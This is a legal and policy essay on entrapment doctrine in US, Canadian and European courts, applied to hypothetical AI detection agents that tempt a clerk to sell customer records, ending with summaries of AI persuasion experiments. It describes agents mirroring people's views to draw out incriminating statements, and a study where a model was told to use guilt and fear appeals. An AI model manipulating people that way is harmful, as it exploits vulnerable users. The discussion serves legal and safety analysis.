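The Court reversed his conviction by five votes to four. The government accepted that it had induced the crime, so the only issues were whether Jacobson was predisposed to commit it and when he had to be. Justice White, for the majority, held that the prosecution must prove that the defendant was disposed to commit the crime "prior to first being approached by Government agents". He agreed that Jacobson was predisposed by May 1987, but held that the prosecution had not shown that this predisposition was independent of the attention the government had directed at him since January 1985. Without such a rule, investigators could spend two years making someone willing to commit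 a crime and then use that willingness to justify the conviction.

White found little evidence of predisposition in Jacobson's life before the first letter. The order of 1984 was lawful and showed at most a "generic inclination" towards a range of things, only some of them criminal. Most people obey laws they disagree with, so a taste for something that used to be legal does not show that a person will break the law to get it. The questionnaires revealed his tastes and political views. In terms of the table, the government had evidence of desire but not of willingness to commit the crime. Meanwhile, the government had been telling him in its letters that he ought to be allowed to buy the material and that buying it was part of a fight against censorship. White added that if the agents had made a single offer and Jacobson had promptly accepted, he would probably have had no defence.

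Justice O'Connor, dissenting, stressed that Jacobson had received two chances to buy illegal material, had taken both, and had asked for more each time. Nobody had begged or threatened him, and he could have thrown the letters away. She thought courts should assess the defendant's state of mind at the moment the government first suggests a crime, because it has induced nothing before then. She warned that under the majority's view, a corrupt official could claim that hearing how much money was available had created his disposition to take a bribe. She also objected that the majority required proof that the defendant was ready to break the law knowingly, although the offence itself did not require him to know he was breaking the law.

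O'Connor also pointed out that an unannounced offer of such material would shock people who had no interest in it, so the inspectors used questionnaires to find out who did. It would be perverse to punish the inspectors for taking care. But they could have asked about people's interests without also arguing in their letters that the law was illegitimate. An agent that screens people before making an offer is legally safer if it only asks about their interests.

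Jacobson's victory was of limited benefit to him. Colquitt (2004), in *Rethinking Entrapment*, points out that he had already been arrested, jailed and publicly disgraced, and had finished his sentence of community service, before the Court overturned his conviction.

### The dentist who wanted to be a banker

Two years later the Seventh Circuit considered two men who were willing to offend but apparently incapable of it. William Pickard, an orthodontist in Arkansas, and Arnold Hollingsworth, a farmer, had set themselves up as international bankers with no training or contacts. Their company obtained two foreign banking licences but never attracted a customer. In May 1990 Pickard advertised one of the licences in *USA Today* for $29,950. The only person to answer was a customs agent, who had seen the advertisement on the day he attended a money-laundering seminar.

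The agent, calling himself Tom Hinch, said he had a lot of cash to deposit abroad. Pickard suggested splitting it into sums below $10,000, which banks did not have to report. The talks lapsed for more than five months, until Hinch called again with $200,000 of government money. Pickard and Hollingsworth moved all of it in return for fees, and officers arrested them on the day of another transfer. A jury convicted both men.

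In *United States v. Hollingsworth*, Posner (1994), writing for six of the eleven judges, ordered the defendants' acquittal. He read *Jacobson* as protecting anyone who would probably have stayed within the law if left alone. Willingness was therefore not enough to establish predisposition, which has "positional as well as dispositional force". The defendant's training, experience, job or acquaintances must also make it likely that some real criminal would have drawn him into the crime if the government had not. An official who can take bribes and a gun dealer who can sell illegally are both in that position. Posner thought no real money launderer would have done business with Pickard.

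Posner illustrated this with a man who would happily forge money but does not know how. The government buys him a printer, paper and ink, hires his staff, and leaves him only a button to press. The government's lawyer conceded that this man would have a strong case. But Posner thought someone could lack a tool and still be predisposed. If Pickard had already decided to smuggle arms to Cuba and an agent merely told him where to buy a boat, he would have been predisposed, because someone else might well have supplied the boat.

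The five dissenters disputed both the rule and the majority's description of Pickard. Judge Coffey noted that Pickard himself had proposed splitting the deposits and had searched Hinch for a microphone. Judge Easterbrook thought Pickard could have entered the "booming private market" in currency offences without help, as people with less money and intelligence do. Judge Ripple considered a person's preparations to be evidence of predisposition but not a separate requirement. He feared that the rule would protect willing drug dealers who were badly organised, and he saw nothing in the law that limits punishment to people who are immediately dangerous.

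Easterbrook's factual objection is a good one, because nobody knew how likely a real launderer was to recruit Pickard, and Posner relied heavily on the prosecution's failure to prove it. Ripple's objection is harder to answer, because incompetent people can be dangerous once they find a competent partner. The Second Circuit later rejected Posner's rule for this reason, and added that a congressman's position gives him the power to sell favours but does not show that he had thought of selling them. The added point does not count against Posner's rule, which required willingness as well as position. A Fifth Circuit panel reversed a conviction for lack of "positional predisposition", but the full court vacated that ruling. According to the legal scholar McAdams, other circuits have struggled with the issue and rarely resolved it.

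Oddly, Posner's test offers the clerk little protection, because a clerk with a password is in much the same position as an official who can take bribes. The test would better protect a cleaner who has no access to the records. If the detection agent taught the cleaner how to get into the system and where to send the file, it would be doing what the government did for the imaginary forger. An agent built on a language model could give such instructions in an ordinary conversation, without anyone deciding that it should.

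### The Newburgh Four

*Cromitie* concerned a man who talked about violence for months and did very little. On 13 June 2008 James Cromitie approached Shahed Hussain outside a mosque in Newburgh, New York. Hussain was a paid FBI informant with a fraud conviction, posing as a wealthy Pakistani businessman. Cromitie was 42, had convictions for petty drug offences, and earned less than $14,000 a year on the night shift at Walmart. Hussain testified that in this first conversation, which nobody recorded, Cromitie said he wanted "to die like a shahid, a martyr" and "to do something to America".

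During the eleven months before Cromitie's arrest, Hussain claimed to represent a Pakistani terrorist group and offered to supply guns and missiles. According to the Second Circuit, his inducements included $250,000, a barber shop costing $70,000, a BMW (a Mercedes, according to the dissent) and a two-week family holiday in Puerto Rico. Hussain told the jury that "$250,000" was a code word for the cost of the operation, which the court found impossible to believe. He also testified that the FBI had told him to "go a little bit harder" on Cromitie.

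Cromitie was enthusiastic in conversation, but he kept drifting away. In December 2008 he said he would try one more move and then stop, but moments later he mentioned a plan B. Hussain then went to Pakistan for more than eight weeks. When he returned in February 2009, Cromitie told him, "I just dropped everything", but said in the same conversation that he still wanted to go ahead. The next day Cromitie photographed aircraft at Stewart Airport with a camera Hussain had bought him. He said he was going to North Carolina, and Hussain could not reach him for six weeks. A neighbour later testified that Cromitie had sold him the camera.

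On 5 April 2009 Cromitie called Hussain and said he had to make some money. Hussain replied, "I can make you 250,000 dollars, but you don't want it". (The trial judge's later orders date this call to April 2008, which must be a slip, because the men didn't meet until two months after that.) Cromitie asked him to come over. By the end of the month David Williams, Onta Williams and Laguerre Payen had joined as lookouts, after being offered $5,000 each. The FBI provided three fake bombs and two fake missiles. On 20 May Cromitie put the bombs in cars outside two synagogues in the Bronx, and agents arrested all four men. The jury convicted them after eight days of deliberation, and each received the mandatory minimum of 25 years.

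All three appeal judges accepted that the government had induced Cromitie, that he had committed no similar crimes before, and that he had not agreed readily. The only remaining way to show predisposition was Hand's "already formed design". The majority of two held that in a terrorism case this "need be only a rather generalized idea or intent to inflict harm" on American interests. They reasoned that people who join terrorist groups already have a grievance and are willing to act, and that the recruiter supplies the target and the plan.

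In *United States v. Cromitie*, Jacobs (2013) dissented as to Cromitie alone. He wrote of Cromitie's remarks about martyrdom and America, "These are wishes, not designs." Cromitie had also said that he had wanted to attack America since he was seven, and Jacobs replied in a footnote that he himself had wanted to be a fireman at that age. Jacobs argued that entrapment is the process of turning a vague idea into an act, so there would be no defence left if a vague idea were enough to show predisposition.

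The majority's description of terrorist recruits is plausible, but Jacobs has the better argument on this point because the majority treats a desire to do harm as if it were a plan. A man with a general wish to do harm may still refuse when someone proposes a particular attack, and Cromitie's months of delay were evidence that he might.

The Second Circuit ruled unanimously against the other three men. None of them had expressed any known interest in terrorism before Cromitie approached them, and there was no direct evidence of how he had done so. But they joined within days, which the court counted as ready agreement. It admitted in a footnote that relying on ready agreement is troublesome, because someone who agrees promptly may have long wanted to commit the crime or may never have thought of it until that moment. The court tentatively answered that juries can judge who would have said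 the same to a real criminal.

The trial judge had declined to overturn the convictions, although she said at sentencing that there would have been no crime if the government had not "instigated it, planned it, and brought it to fruition". In July 2023 she ordered the release of the three lookouts, describing them as men whom an informant had drawn into crimes they "never could have dreamed up on their own" (McMahon, 2023, *United States v. Williams*). She granted Cromitie's motion for early release in January 2024, writing that he had only pretended to be a terrorist and had "strung Hussain along" for six months (McMahon, 2024, *United States v. Cromitie*). Her orders changed only the sentences, which she believed the government had fixed at 25 years by adding missiles to the plot. The convictions stand because a judge cannot revisit them on a motion for early release.

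In *Statutory Adoption of the Objective Test for Entrapment*, Gibson (2022) partly blames the subjective test for such operations and wants Congress to adopt the Model Penal Code's test instead. Under that test, the dispute over Cromitie's "design" would have been irrelevant.

### Would it have happened anyway?

All these arguments depend on whether the person would have committed the offence without the investigator, and if so, when. The trial judge in *Cromitie* was convinced that nothing like the events of 20 May would have happened if the FBI had only watched the defendant. The Second Circuit did not dispute this, but replied that he might still have joined a plot if a real terrorist had recruited him.

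Both can be right, because they imagine different worlds. The judge removed Hussain and put nobody in his place, while the appeal court replaced him with a genuine recruiter. Posner's test connects the two by asking how likely it was that a genuine recruiter would turn up. For someone who would never act alone, the chance of offending in a given year is roughly

chance that a real criminal asks × chance that the person then says yes.

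Suppose a clerk has a one in a hundred chance each year of getting an offer from a real buyer, and would accept an ordinary offer half the time. The chance of a sale is then one in 200 a year, or about 14% over a thirty-year career if nothing changes. If a detection agent makes the same offer, the chance of a sale that day is one in two. In this invented example, whether the clerk "would have done it anyway" depends on the period considered. The claim is almost certainly false for this year and probably false for a whole career, but the clerk is still a real risk to customers.

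Posner wrote that an inducement that affects only the timing of an offence does not create the offence. That seems right if the person would otherwise have offended a week later. He did not say how long the gap can be before the inducement counts as creating the crime, and any limit would be somewhat arbitrary.

It is also hard to decide what counts as the same offence. Cromitie might one day have hurt somebody in anger, but it is far less likely that he would have acquired anti-aircraft missiles. The more broadly a court describes the crime, the easier it is to say that the defendant would have committed it anyway. But Cromitie's charges and sentence depended on the narrow description, which included the missiles. If investigators rely on a general readiness to do harm, they have a weak case for a sentence based on details they added themselves.

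Some philosophers have doubted that whether the target would have offended anyway settles what is wrong with entrapment. In *The Serpent Beguiled Me and I Did Eat* (1985), Gerald Dworkin objected to officials inviting people to do what it is their job to prevent, an objection that applies even when the target was already willing. Hill, McLeod and Tanyi, in *The Concept of Entrapment* (2018), define entrapment mainly by what the entrapping party intends and does. Their definition covers private parties as well as the police, and deliberately leaves open whether a given case is permissible and who is to blame. In later work they argue that the charge that the state acts incoherently, by pursuing contrary ends, applies to every case of entrapment only if officials have an absolute duty never to create crimes. That premise is demanding because it would rule out many stings that courts accept.

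Even if these philosophers are right about the investigator's conduct, whether the investigator has found an offender still depends on what the target would have done without the investigator's involvement.

### The clerk who only daydreamed

Suppose the clerk has sometimes imagined selling the customer records, paying off the debt and leaving the job, but has never looked for a buyer and never would have. The clerk has the desire and a password that provides part of the means, but no plan. Whether the clerk is willing depends on whether they would also have refused a buyer who approached them.

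The clerk may be someone who would never have initiated a sale. If an agent asks once, at the going price, and the clerk agrees immediately, an American court would normally infer predisposition from the quick answer. The agent has learned that the clerk would sell to an ordinary buyer, and an employer could reasonably respond by restricting access to the records. But calling the clerk a data thief whom the agent discovered would go too far, because without the agent there might never have been a theft.

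Or it may mean that the clerk would have refused a real buyer too. In that case, if the clerk says yes to the agent, the agent must have done something a real buyer would not, such as spending three weeks on a friendship. The old daydream helps explain the sale but does not make the clerk predisposed. On White's reasoning, it is at most an inclination. Under the *Cromitie* majority's approach to terrorism, though, a similar fantasy about attacking a government might count as a design.

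The difference matters more if conversation with AI mainly moves people who already sympathise with an idea. Daydreamers would then be the people a persuasive agent is most likely to turn into offenders, and their daydreams would look like proof that they had been offenders all along. Posner gave the best reason to resist that conclusion when he wrote that it is not the job of criminal law "to purify thoughts and perfect character".

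### When the conversation supplies the proof

The clerk's daydreams leave no evidence until somebody asks about them. Suppose that in Version C the agent complains about its own employer in the first week and asks whether the clerk ever feels the same. In the second week it wonders aloud what the records might be worth. The clerk, who enjoys the agent's company, says the thought has crossed their mind. When the agent asks for how long, the clerk says "years". The clerk sells the records in the third week. A prosecutor can quote the clerk as admitting to years of interest before the agent appeared. The statement describes the time before contact, but the clerk made it in answer to the agent's question and had a reason to please the agent.

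In *Cromitie*, similarly, the remark about being seven years old came after Hussain asked whether Cromitie had ever thought about "doing something here". When Hussain asked for his best targets in New York, Cromitie named the George Washington Bridge. The majority saw no badgering in these exchanges and treated the answers as independent of any inducement. Jacobs thought that months of affection and offers of money had influenced all of them. Even without badgering, a question can influence the answer, particularly when the person asking is a rich friend who hopes for a yes.

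Cromitie's statements about himself were also unreliable. He claimed to have bombed a police station in 1994, and McMahon later concluded that he had fed Hussain "lie after lie about his past". She added in 2024 that his hateful rhetoric was often the same as Hussain's. If he invented a violent past to impress Hussain, his claim to have always wanted to attack America may also have been false.

The Second Circuit recognised that the defence would disappear if any induced statement could prove predisposition, so what a defendant says after contact counts only if it is independent of the government's attention. The court criticised the jury instructions for leaving out this condition, although the defence had not objected to that wording. But it thought that a defendant could plausibly blame the inducement for a revealing statement only in a "rare situation". That assumption suits a brief drug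 deal, but not an agent whose method is to draw people out over several weeks.

Automation makes the problem worse. Colquitt describes a missile sting in which an informant and a British merchant, Hemant Lakhani, had more than 150 conversations in 21 months. A detection agent could have that many in a few weeks. It can mirror the person's opinions throughout, and every extra day of conversation gives an investigator more statements to choose from. Mirroring does not always work. Jacobson, for example, kept telling "Carl Long" that he liked adults. But if the agent keeps asking for incriminating statements, the log will probably contain some.

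Some parts of a chat log are still useful evidence of predisposition. If the clerk mentions a sale made before contact and investigators can trace the payment, the agent cannot have caused that sale. An unprompted offer in the clerk's first message is better evidence than the same offer in the third week. Evidence from outside the conversation, such as a file the clerk copied before the agent made contact, is better still. If the only evidence of earlier readiness is what the clerk told an agent that acted as a friend and kept asking, it shows very little about the clerk before contact.

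## Suspicion: who may be tested at all?

Most courts would accept the single request in Version B as an ordinary opportunity. The investigators may still have had no reason to write to this clerk rather than a colleague. Canadian courts treat the choice of target as a separate question from inducement, and the police can lose a case on it even if they applied no pressure.

Suspicion also differs from predisposition because it depends on what the investigators knew when they made the offer. A clerk who has secretly sold records for years is predisposed, but investigators who chose the clerk at random had no grounds for suspicion. *Random virtue-testing* means offering people the chance to offend without prior grounds to suspect either them or the place where they are.

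### People and places

The Supreme Court of Canada laid down its rule in *R. v. Mack* (1988), after a police informer had pressed a man for six months to supply drugs. Under *Mack*, the police can entrap someone in either of two ways:

- They offer an opportunity to offend without reasonably suspecting that the person is already engaged in crime, and outside a *bona fide inquiry*, meaning a genuine investigation of a place where they reasonably suspect crime.
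- They have the necessary grounds, but go beyond offering an opportunity and induce the offence.

If the accused proves either one, the judge stays the case. Reasonable suspicion is a fairly low standard. The police need to show only a reasonable possibility of crime, but they must support this with facts that a judge can check, not just a hunch.

*Forecasting Crime?* (Zaia, 2020) recounts an example of a bona fide inquiry that the judges gave in *Mack*. If travellers complain of thefts at a bus terminal, the police may leave a handbag there and arrest whoever takes it. They have grounds to suspect that thefts are happening at the terminal, even though they suspect nobody in particular.

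*R. v. Barnes* (1991) involved a much bigger place. Vancouver police knew of heavy drug dealing around the Granville Mall, and an undercover officer asked Barnes for drugs on a hunch. The Court agreed that she had no reasonable suspicion of him personally, but upheld the operation because the police could make the same offer to anyone associated with the six-block area. Justice McLachlin dissented, arguing that people should be able to go about their daily lives without running into secret police techniques. The Court had already conceded in *Mack* that such inquiries would inevitably draw in some people who would otherwise have stayed out of crime.

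### A name and a telephone number

The Supreme Court of Canada's *R. v. Ahmad* (2020) concerned two men whom Toronto police had phoned after unverified tips. The first tip was that "Romeo" was selling drugs from a certain phone number. An officer called it and asked the man who answered, Javid Ahmad, whether he went by that name. Ahmad did not deny it. The officer said, "You can help me out?" and Ahmad replied, "what do you need?" The officer asked for two grams of cocaine only after that reply. In the second case, Landon Williams confirmed that he was "Jay", and the officer immediately asked for $80 worth of crack.

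The judges unanimously upheld Ahmad's conviction and stayed the case against Williams by five votes to four. The majority held that a bare tip is not reasonable suspicion, though the police may build on it during the call before they make an offer. Ahmad's reply to the drug slang, added to the tip, gave them reasonable suspicion, but Williams had said nothing incriminating before he received an offer. Under the majority's definition, an officer has offered an opportunity to traffic drugs if the other person can commit the offence just by answering "yes" to what the officer said.

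The majority required suspicion for several reasons. Without it, the police could intrude on people's private lives because of malice or gossip. They would also cause some crimes that would not otherwise happen, and this risk is greatest when the person is vulnerable. A rule against bad faith would not replace this requirement, because a poor defendant can rarely prove what an officer was thinking. Since the standard concerns the police and not the accused, it protects everyone, including people who were ready to offend.

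Justice Moldaver, writing for the four dissenters, thought an ordinary observer would be bewildered that Ahmad's case was acceptable and Williams's was an abuse. The two officers had done almost the same thing, and the outcome depended on the order of a few sentences. He proposed a looser test with three conditions: the police must have a genuine law enforcement purpose, have facts beyond a hunch, and direct the inquiry at a specific type of crime in a tightly limited place. A judge would then ask whether society would regard the investigation as abusive, considering how many people it might affect.

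The legal scholar Steven Penney would go further. In *Entrapment Minimalism* (2019), he argues for dropping the suspicion requirement and keeping the rule against inducement. There is a good case for this. Someone who has no drugs to sell can say "wrong number" and lose half a minute, and a dealer hears the same request from customers all day. If the police add no pressure and offer no unusual reward, it is hard to see how they have wronged Williams, who sold crack to an officer twice.

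The dissenters seem right that little was at stake in a call to one number, but their argument weakens as the number of calls grows. Penney's position would appear to permit a single polite offer to each of ten thousand people, because such offers involve no inducement. Even if only a small proportion accepted, the result would be many offences. Moldaver's test would probably forbid the offers, because he considers how many people are affected and requires a limited place. The dispute between Moldaver and the majority therefore matters less for automated agents than it did for Williams.

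### How precise is a website?

A website is harder for the police to define exactly than a telephone number because it has no obvious boundaries. The Supreme Court of Canada's *R. v. Ramelson* (2022) concerned Project Raphael, in which police in York Region, near Toronto, placed advertisements in the escort section of Backpage, a classified advertising site. The advertisements gave an age of 18, the lowest the site allowed, but used words that suggested someone younger. After a man agreed to pay for sex, an officer texted him that the seller was under age. Police arrested those who still came to the hotel, a total of 104 men in 20 days of operation between 2014 and 2017.

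Corey Ramelson was told 27 minutes into the conversation that he was writing to two 14-year-old girls, and he went to meet them anyway. The trial judge convicted him but later stayed the case, reasoning that most activity in the escort section involved adults and that the police had no grounds to think Ramelson was looking for a child.

The Supreme Court of Canada unanimously disagreed. It accepted that an entire website will rarely be a precise enough space, particularly if people use it for many purposes, although a dark-web drug market might be. But it defined the space in this case as advertisements that emphasised the seller's extreme youth within one regional escort section. The police had evidence about that space. They had identified 85 juvenile sex workers in the region between 2011 and 2016, and a two-week operation in 2013 had found nine.

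To decide whether the police have drawn a space narrowly enough, a Canadian court looks at six factors from *Ahmad*:

- how serious the suspected crime is
- the time of day, and how many people and activities the inquiry might affect
- whether profiling, stereotypes or people's vulnerabilities influenced the choice of place
- how much privacy people expect there
- how important the place is to free expression
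- whether the police had less intrusive methods.

The judges in *Ramelson* added that how the police act online may matter as much as where they act. A user of Backpage had to open a particular advertisement and send a text message before meeting an officer, whereas the police could approach anyone walking through the Granville Mall. The police had also modelled their advertisements on existing ones, which linked the place of the offer to the place where they suspected crime.

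This definition narrows the field less than it appears to. Anyone browsing the escort section could see the advertisements, which gave a legal age and showed an officer in her thirties. The inspector in charge knew that some of the men replying wanted only adults. The police kept no count of the replies, but most of the men seem to have left when told she was underage, and the Court accepted that the project probably affected many people who would not have offended independently. It still regarded men who were merely indifferent to age as legitimate targets, because the offence lies in agreeing to go ahead after learning the age. A plain statement of age and an easy chance to leave did more than the boundaries of the space to separate the men who would go ahead from those who would not.

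The Supreme Court of Canada also held that, once police have grounds for suspicion, any crime they offer must be rationally connected and proportionate to the one they suspect. Officers suspected that buyers were seeking under-18s, but by claiming to be 14 they exposed the men to charges of luring a child under 16. The Court allowed this because the offences were similar and their minimum sentences differed by only six months. The Sweetie researchers would have found this rule harder to meet in the 290 cases where they invented an eight-year-old sister.

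### Suspects whom the police had reason to watch

Even when the police have grounds to suspect someone, there are limits on what they may do next. In *R. v. Nuttall* (2018), the British Columbia Court of Appeal considered the case of John Nuttall and Amanda Korody, a couple who had planted what they believed were pressure-cooker bombs at the provincial legislature. According to Chiao's *Policing Entrapment*, the investigation began after the police heard that Nuttall was expressing violent jihadist views and Canada's intelligence agency told them that he had tried to buy potassium nitrate, which can be used to make explosives.

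The police also knew a good deal about how vulnerable the couple were. A psychiatric nurse who had assessed Nuttall believed he was developmentally delayed. He had also suffered a head injury. Both had problems with drugs or alcohol, had recently been homeless, and were living on public assistance with few social contacts. Nuttall's own schemes were fantastical, and one involved seizing a nuclear submarine. The undercover officer steered him back to the pressure cookers, made suggestions about the target and timing, gave him spiritual guidance and led him away from more moderate religious views.

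The trial judge stayed the case and the Court of Appeal agreed, finding that the police had "manufactured the crime" and were the main actors in it. Nuttall had wanted to commit some act of terrorism, but the court thought the couple very unlikely to have carried one out on their own. Chiao knew of no other terrorism case in North America in which an entrapment claim had succeeded, and doubts that Canadian judges would have upheld Cromitie's conviction.

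In *Abdelhaleem*, another Canadian terrorism case, the court rejected the entrapment claim. The accused approached an informant, said he supported a plan to explode truck bombs in Toronto, and repeatedly asked for help obtaining chemicals. He ordered and paid for several tonnes. A workable plan already existed, so the informant did not need to develop one from a fantasy. A detection agent trained to be helpful could easily do to someone like Nuttall what the undercover officer did, by answering each impossible scheme with a more practical suggestion.

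### Europe and the United States

The European Court of Human Rights asks whether the police incited the offence. It treats the grounds for suspicion as part of the evidence, so a lack of suspicion does not in itself amount to entrapment. In *Teixeira de Castro v. Portugal* (1998), two plain-clothes officers were looking for a heroin supplier when an acquaintance mentioned Teixeira de Castro. They went to his home and asked for 20 grams. He had no criminal record and no drugs in the house, and had to get the heroin from somebody else. The Court found his trial unfair because the officers had not investigated in an "essentially passive manner" and nothing suggested that he would have committed the offence without them.

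*Ramanauskas v. Lithuania* (2008) concerned a prosecutor who accepted a bribe after an anti-corruption officer had offered it several times. The authorities had only rumours that he was corrupt. The Court again found a violation. It held that once a defendant makes a plausible claim of incitement, the prosecution must disprove it, whereas in Canada the accused must prove entrapment.

The applicant in *Bannikova v. Russia* (2010) lost because Russian agents had recorded her discussing a sale of cannabis before their undercover buyer became involved, so he had joined an offence already under way. The Court also set out a two-step test. It first examines the grounds for suspicion and the agents' behaviour. If it is still unclear whether the agents incited the offence, the Court asks whether the national courts gave the defendant a fair opportunity to argue incitement, including access to the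 relevant evidence.

US federal entrapment law has no general rule that investigators must suspect a person before testing them. The inspectors in *Jacobson* found his name on a bookshop's mailing list, and Justice O'Connor warned in her dissent that readmight take the majority to require reasonable suspicion before an investigation starts, which the Court had never done. The majority's rule does protect people indirectly, because predisposition is difficult to prove when the government knew nothing about the person. But it doesn't protect someone who accepts an ordinary offer at once. An agency could send Version B to every clerk in the country, and those who promptly agreed would have little prospect of an entrapment defence.

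### Thousands of conversations at once

The officers around the Granville Mall had to approach people one at a time, which limited how many they could test. Project Raphael reached far more people. Its first advertisements drew more replies than the officers could handle, though an AI agent could have answered them all. The officers stopped accepting e-mail and later lowered the stated age, partly to concentrate on the gravest offences.

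The Supreme Court of Canada foresaw part of this problem when it observed that remote communication greatly increases the number of people to whom the police can offer opportunities. A British Columbia civil liberties group, BCCLA (2021), told the judges before they decided *Ramelson* that loosely defined online spaces would let the police test hundreds or thousands of innocent people. A human team doesn't have time to test everyone within a badly drawn boundary, which partly limits the harm, but only the boundary limits how many people an automated agent tests.

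Automation would also widen a gap in the Canadian rule. The police need suspicion before they offer someone an opportunity to commit a crime, but Zaia notes that officers without any grounds may hold extensive discussions with someone as long as they make no formal offer. An agent could therefore chat with ten thousand people, ask each something like "You can help me out?", and make an offer only to those whose answers sounded suspicious. This would follow the order of events that the Court approved in Ahmad's case. But thousands of others would have had a private conversation with a police agent that had no reason to contact them, and the agent's own questions would have prompted some of the suspicious answers.

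One advantage of automation is that a detection agent can easily log every approach and refusal, so a court could see how many people it had approached. In Project Raphael, the lack of records meant that the judges had to guess how many men had replied and how many had withdrawn. The Supreme Court of Canada said that police should consider keeping such data while protecting people's privacy.

### When software chooses the target

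An agent that can talk to anyone needs a way to choose whom to talk to, and software may make that choice too. Police in Los Angeles used a program called LASER to score people, and put the highest scorers on a "Chronic Offender Bulletin". Overwatch scans social media for the same purpose.

Zaia argues that a forecast of this kind could become a "virtual" suspicion, which satisfies the legal test on paper even though nobody in court can examine it. Canadian law does not allow the police to justify entrapment by pointing to the accused's predisposition, but a program trained on criminal records relies heavily on it. People with a record receive high scores, attract more police attention and generate more records for the program to use. The records may also be wrong. Los Angeles police, for example, misclassified about 14,000 serious assaults as minor offences between 2005 and 2012.

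The other difficulty is disclosure. Canadian prosecutors must give the defence all relevant information, and the police must pass it to the prosecutors. But a private company usually owns the software and may refuse to reveal how it works, while the police may argue that disclosure would help criminals avoid detection. The accused then has to prove that the police lacked reasonable suspicion without seeing what made the police suspect them. Under the Strasbourg approach, this secrecy would count against the state, because the defendant must have a fair chance to argue incitement.

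Zaia proposes that officers never act on a prediction alone, that courts demand smaller target areas when the police claim to have more accurate tools, and that an independent body check the data. These proposals are sensible, but Zaia is too optimistic in suggesting that accurate predictions and careful officers would remove any worry about random virtue-testing, because a prediction can be accurate about a group and still be wrong about most of the people in it.

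Canadian law already gives the defence a good answer. *Mack* requires suspicion that a person is already engaged in crime, and a forecast that someone may offend next year is not evidence that they are offending now. The majority in *Ahmad* also required facts that a judge could assess independently of the officer's conclusions, and an unexplained score is a conclusion. The police might reply that courts accept a sniffer dog's reaction even though nobody can explain how the dog reached it. That comparison helps them only if they have tested the program as thoroughly as trained dogs are tested, on people like the accused, and let the defence see the results.

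Suppose now that Canadian police want to send the clerk the single message in Version B. Whether they may do so depends on how they arrived at the clerk:

| Reason for choosing the clerk | Reasonable suspicion? |
|---|---|
| A random draw from all staff | No |
| The clerk is in debt and has a password | No. This shows a motive and the means, but no crime |
| An anonymous caller named the clerk | Not until the police have confirmed something incriminating |
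| A high score from software that nobody can explain | No, for the same reason as the bare tip |
| Stolen records came from the clerk's team of six | Probably, over the team |
| The clerk's account copied the stolen files | Yes, over the clerk |

Version A also requires grounds for suspicion. The police in *Ramelson* likewise posted advertisements and waited for replies, and the judges still required suspicion about the place where the advertisements appeared. An advertisement for customer records would meet this requirement more easily on a market for stolen data than on a general jobs site.

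### Would random selection be fairer?

Officers have often "suspected" people because of their race or neighbourhood, and the majority in *Ahmad* quoted a scholar who calls entrapment a "breeding ground for racial profiling". An agent that chose names by lottery would avoid this bias. On this view, random testing is the fairest method available because everybody is equally likely to be approached, much as any driver may have to stop for a breath test.

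A breath test, however, only detects whether a driver has been drinking, whereas an agent that proposes a crime can cause the crime it is looking for. The lottery would give everyone an equal chance of receiving the proposal, but some people are more likely to give in. A clerk facing eviction finds it hard to refuse an offer that a clerk with savings can ignore. Most of those the lottery caught might well be poor, ill or lonely.

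Chiao adds that most people are neither certain to offend nor certain not to, and might give way at a bad moment. Convicting someone who would probably never have offended prevents very little crime, yet that person bears the full punishment. When offenders are rare in a population, such people can outnumber the real offenders among those caught. Officials who control when and how often temptation arrives can turn ordinary people into criminals, and choosing whom to test by lottery does not reduce that power.

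Investigators can avoid both a lottery and profiling by requiring reasonable suspicion, which means evidence of what someone has done or what is happening in a place. Judges can reject suspicion that rests on a stereotype, but they do not always recognize it, and an area may have many recorded crimes only because the police patrol it heavily. These problems are a reason to examine the evidence more closely before sending an agent in.

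Random selection is useful once the police have grounds to suspect a small group. In *Barnes* the officer picked a man from a crowd on a hunch, and prejudice can influence a hunch. If the stolen records came from a team of six and no evidence singles out any of them, sending all six the same message is fairer than starting with the one the manager dislikes.

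## How far AI conversation changes what people do

Suppose the investigators send all six members of the clerk's team the same message, and one of them sells the records. The conclusions they can draw from the sale depend on how much the message contributed to it. Judges have to estimate this from experience, but researchers can measure it for harmless acts. They have an AI system try to persuade a randomly chosen part of a group to do something, then offer everyone in the group the same chance to do it. The rate among people who received only the offer shows how often people act when given just an opportunity, and the difference between that rate and the rate in the other group is the effect of persuasion.

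The experiments below can show whether a text conversation with an AI system changes what people do at all, and under what conditions. They concern petitions, donations, small investments and lies about dice rolls, and none measures inducement to serious crime.

### Signing, giving and investing

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had 14,779 British adults chat with leading AI models for an average of seven minutes. About four-fifths of them talked to a model that argued for a real petition, on a subject such as nuclear weapons, facial recognition or the treatment of pigs, and hid that it was trying to persuade them. The rest discussed something neutral with the model, such as recycling. Everyone then had the chance to sign. The researchers counted a signature only if the person opened a separate page, entered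 a name and email address, and agreed to receive messages from the campaign.

In September 2025, the persuasive conversations raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points. A second experiment in March 2026, with some newer models and new instructions, produced a rise of 19.7 points. Donations rose less. In the first experiment, people could give away part of a bonus of between 50p and £4, and persuasion raised the average gift by 8p.

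The comparison group received the same petition, so these increases are beyond any effect of just having the opportunity to sign. Out of every 100 people in the 2026 experiment, about 20 more signed after a persuasive conversation than would have signed after a neutral one. But the researchers paid participants to stay and chat, while the target of a sting can stop replying.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, compared talking to an AI with reading one-sided arguments. It involved 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, and covered public policy, investment funds and health supplements. One group read cards with arguments slanted towards one side. The other two groups had at least five exchanges with the company's Gemini 3 Pro model, which argued for one side. The researchers instructed the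 model to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to guilt and fear, with one of these groups. With the other, they gave it only the goal and a warning not to deceive anyone.

Afterwards, every participant had two chances to act. The petitions, charities and products were invented, but participants believed they were real until the researchers explained the experiment at the end. The percentages below are calculated from the published counts.

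| What people agreed to do | Slanted cards | Model with a goal only | Model with instructions to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign a policy petition | 33.6% | 38.8% | 40.3% |
| Donate to a campaign group | 12.1% | 14.6% | 14.7% |
| Consult a financial adviser | 17.0% | 19.2% | 19.7% |
| Invest a small bonus | 52.1% | 59.9% | 62.3% |
| Consult a health adviser | 20.4% | 21.1% | 21.4% |
| Give up money for a supplement trial | 9.7% | 9.9% | 11.0% |

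Only the differences for the petition and the investment were statistically significant. Both are smaller than those in the British petition experiments, perhaps because the comparison group had also read one-sided arguments. The model had almost no effect on what people did about their health. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that safety training made the model dull on that subject, and participants rated it as more repetitive and less engaging there. The researchers conclude that a result in one field does not predict the result in another, so figures for petitions are weak evidence about drug dealing or data theft.

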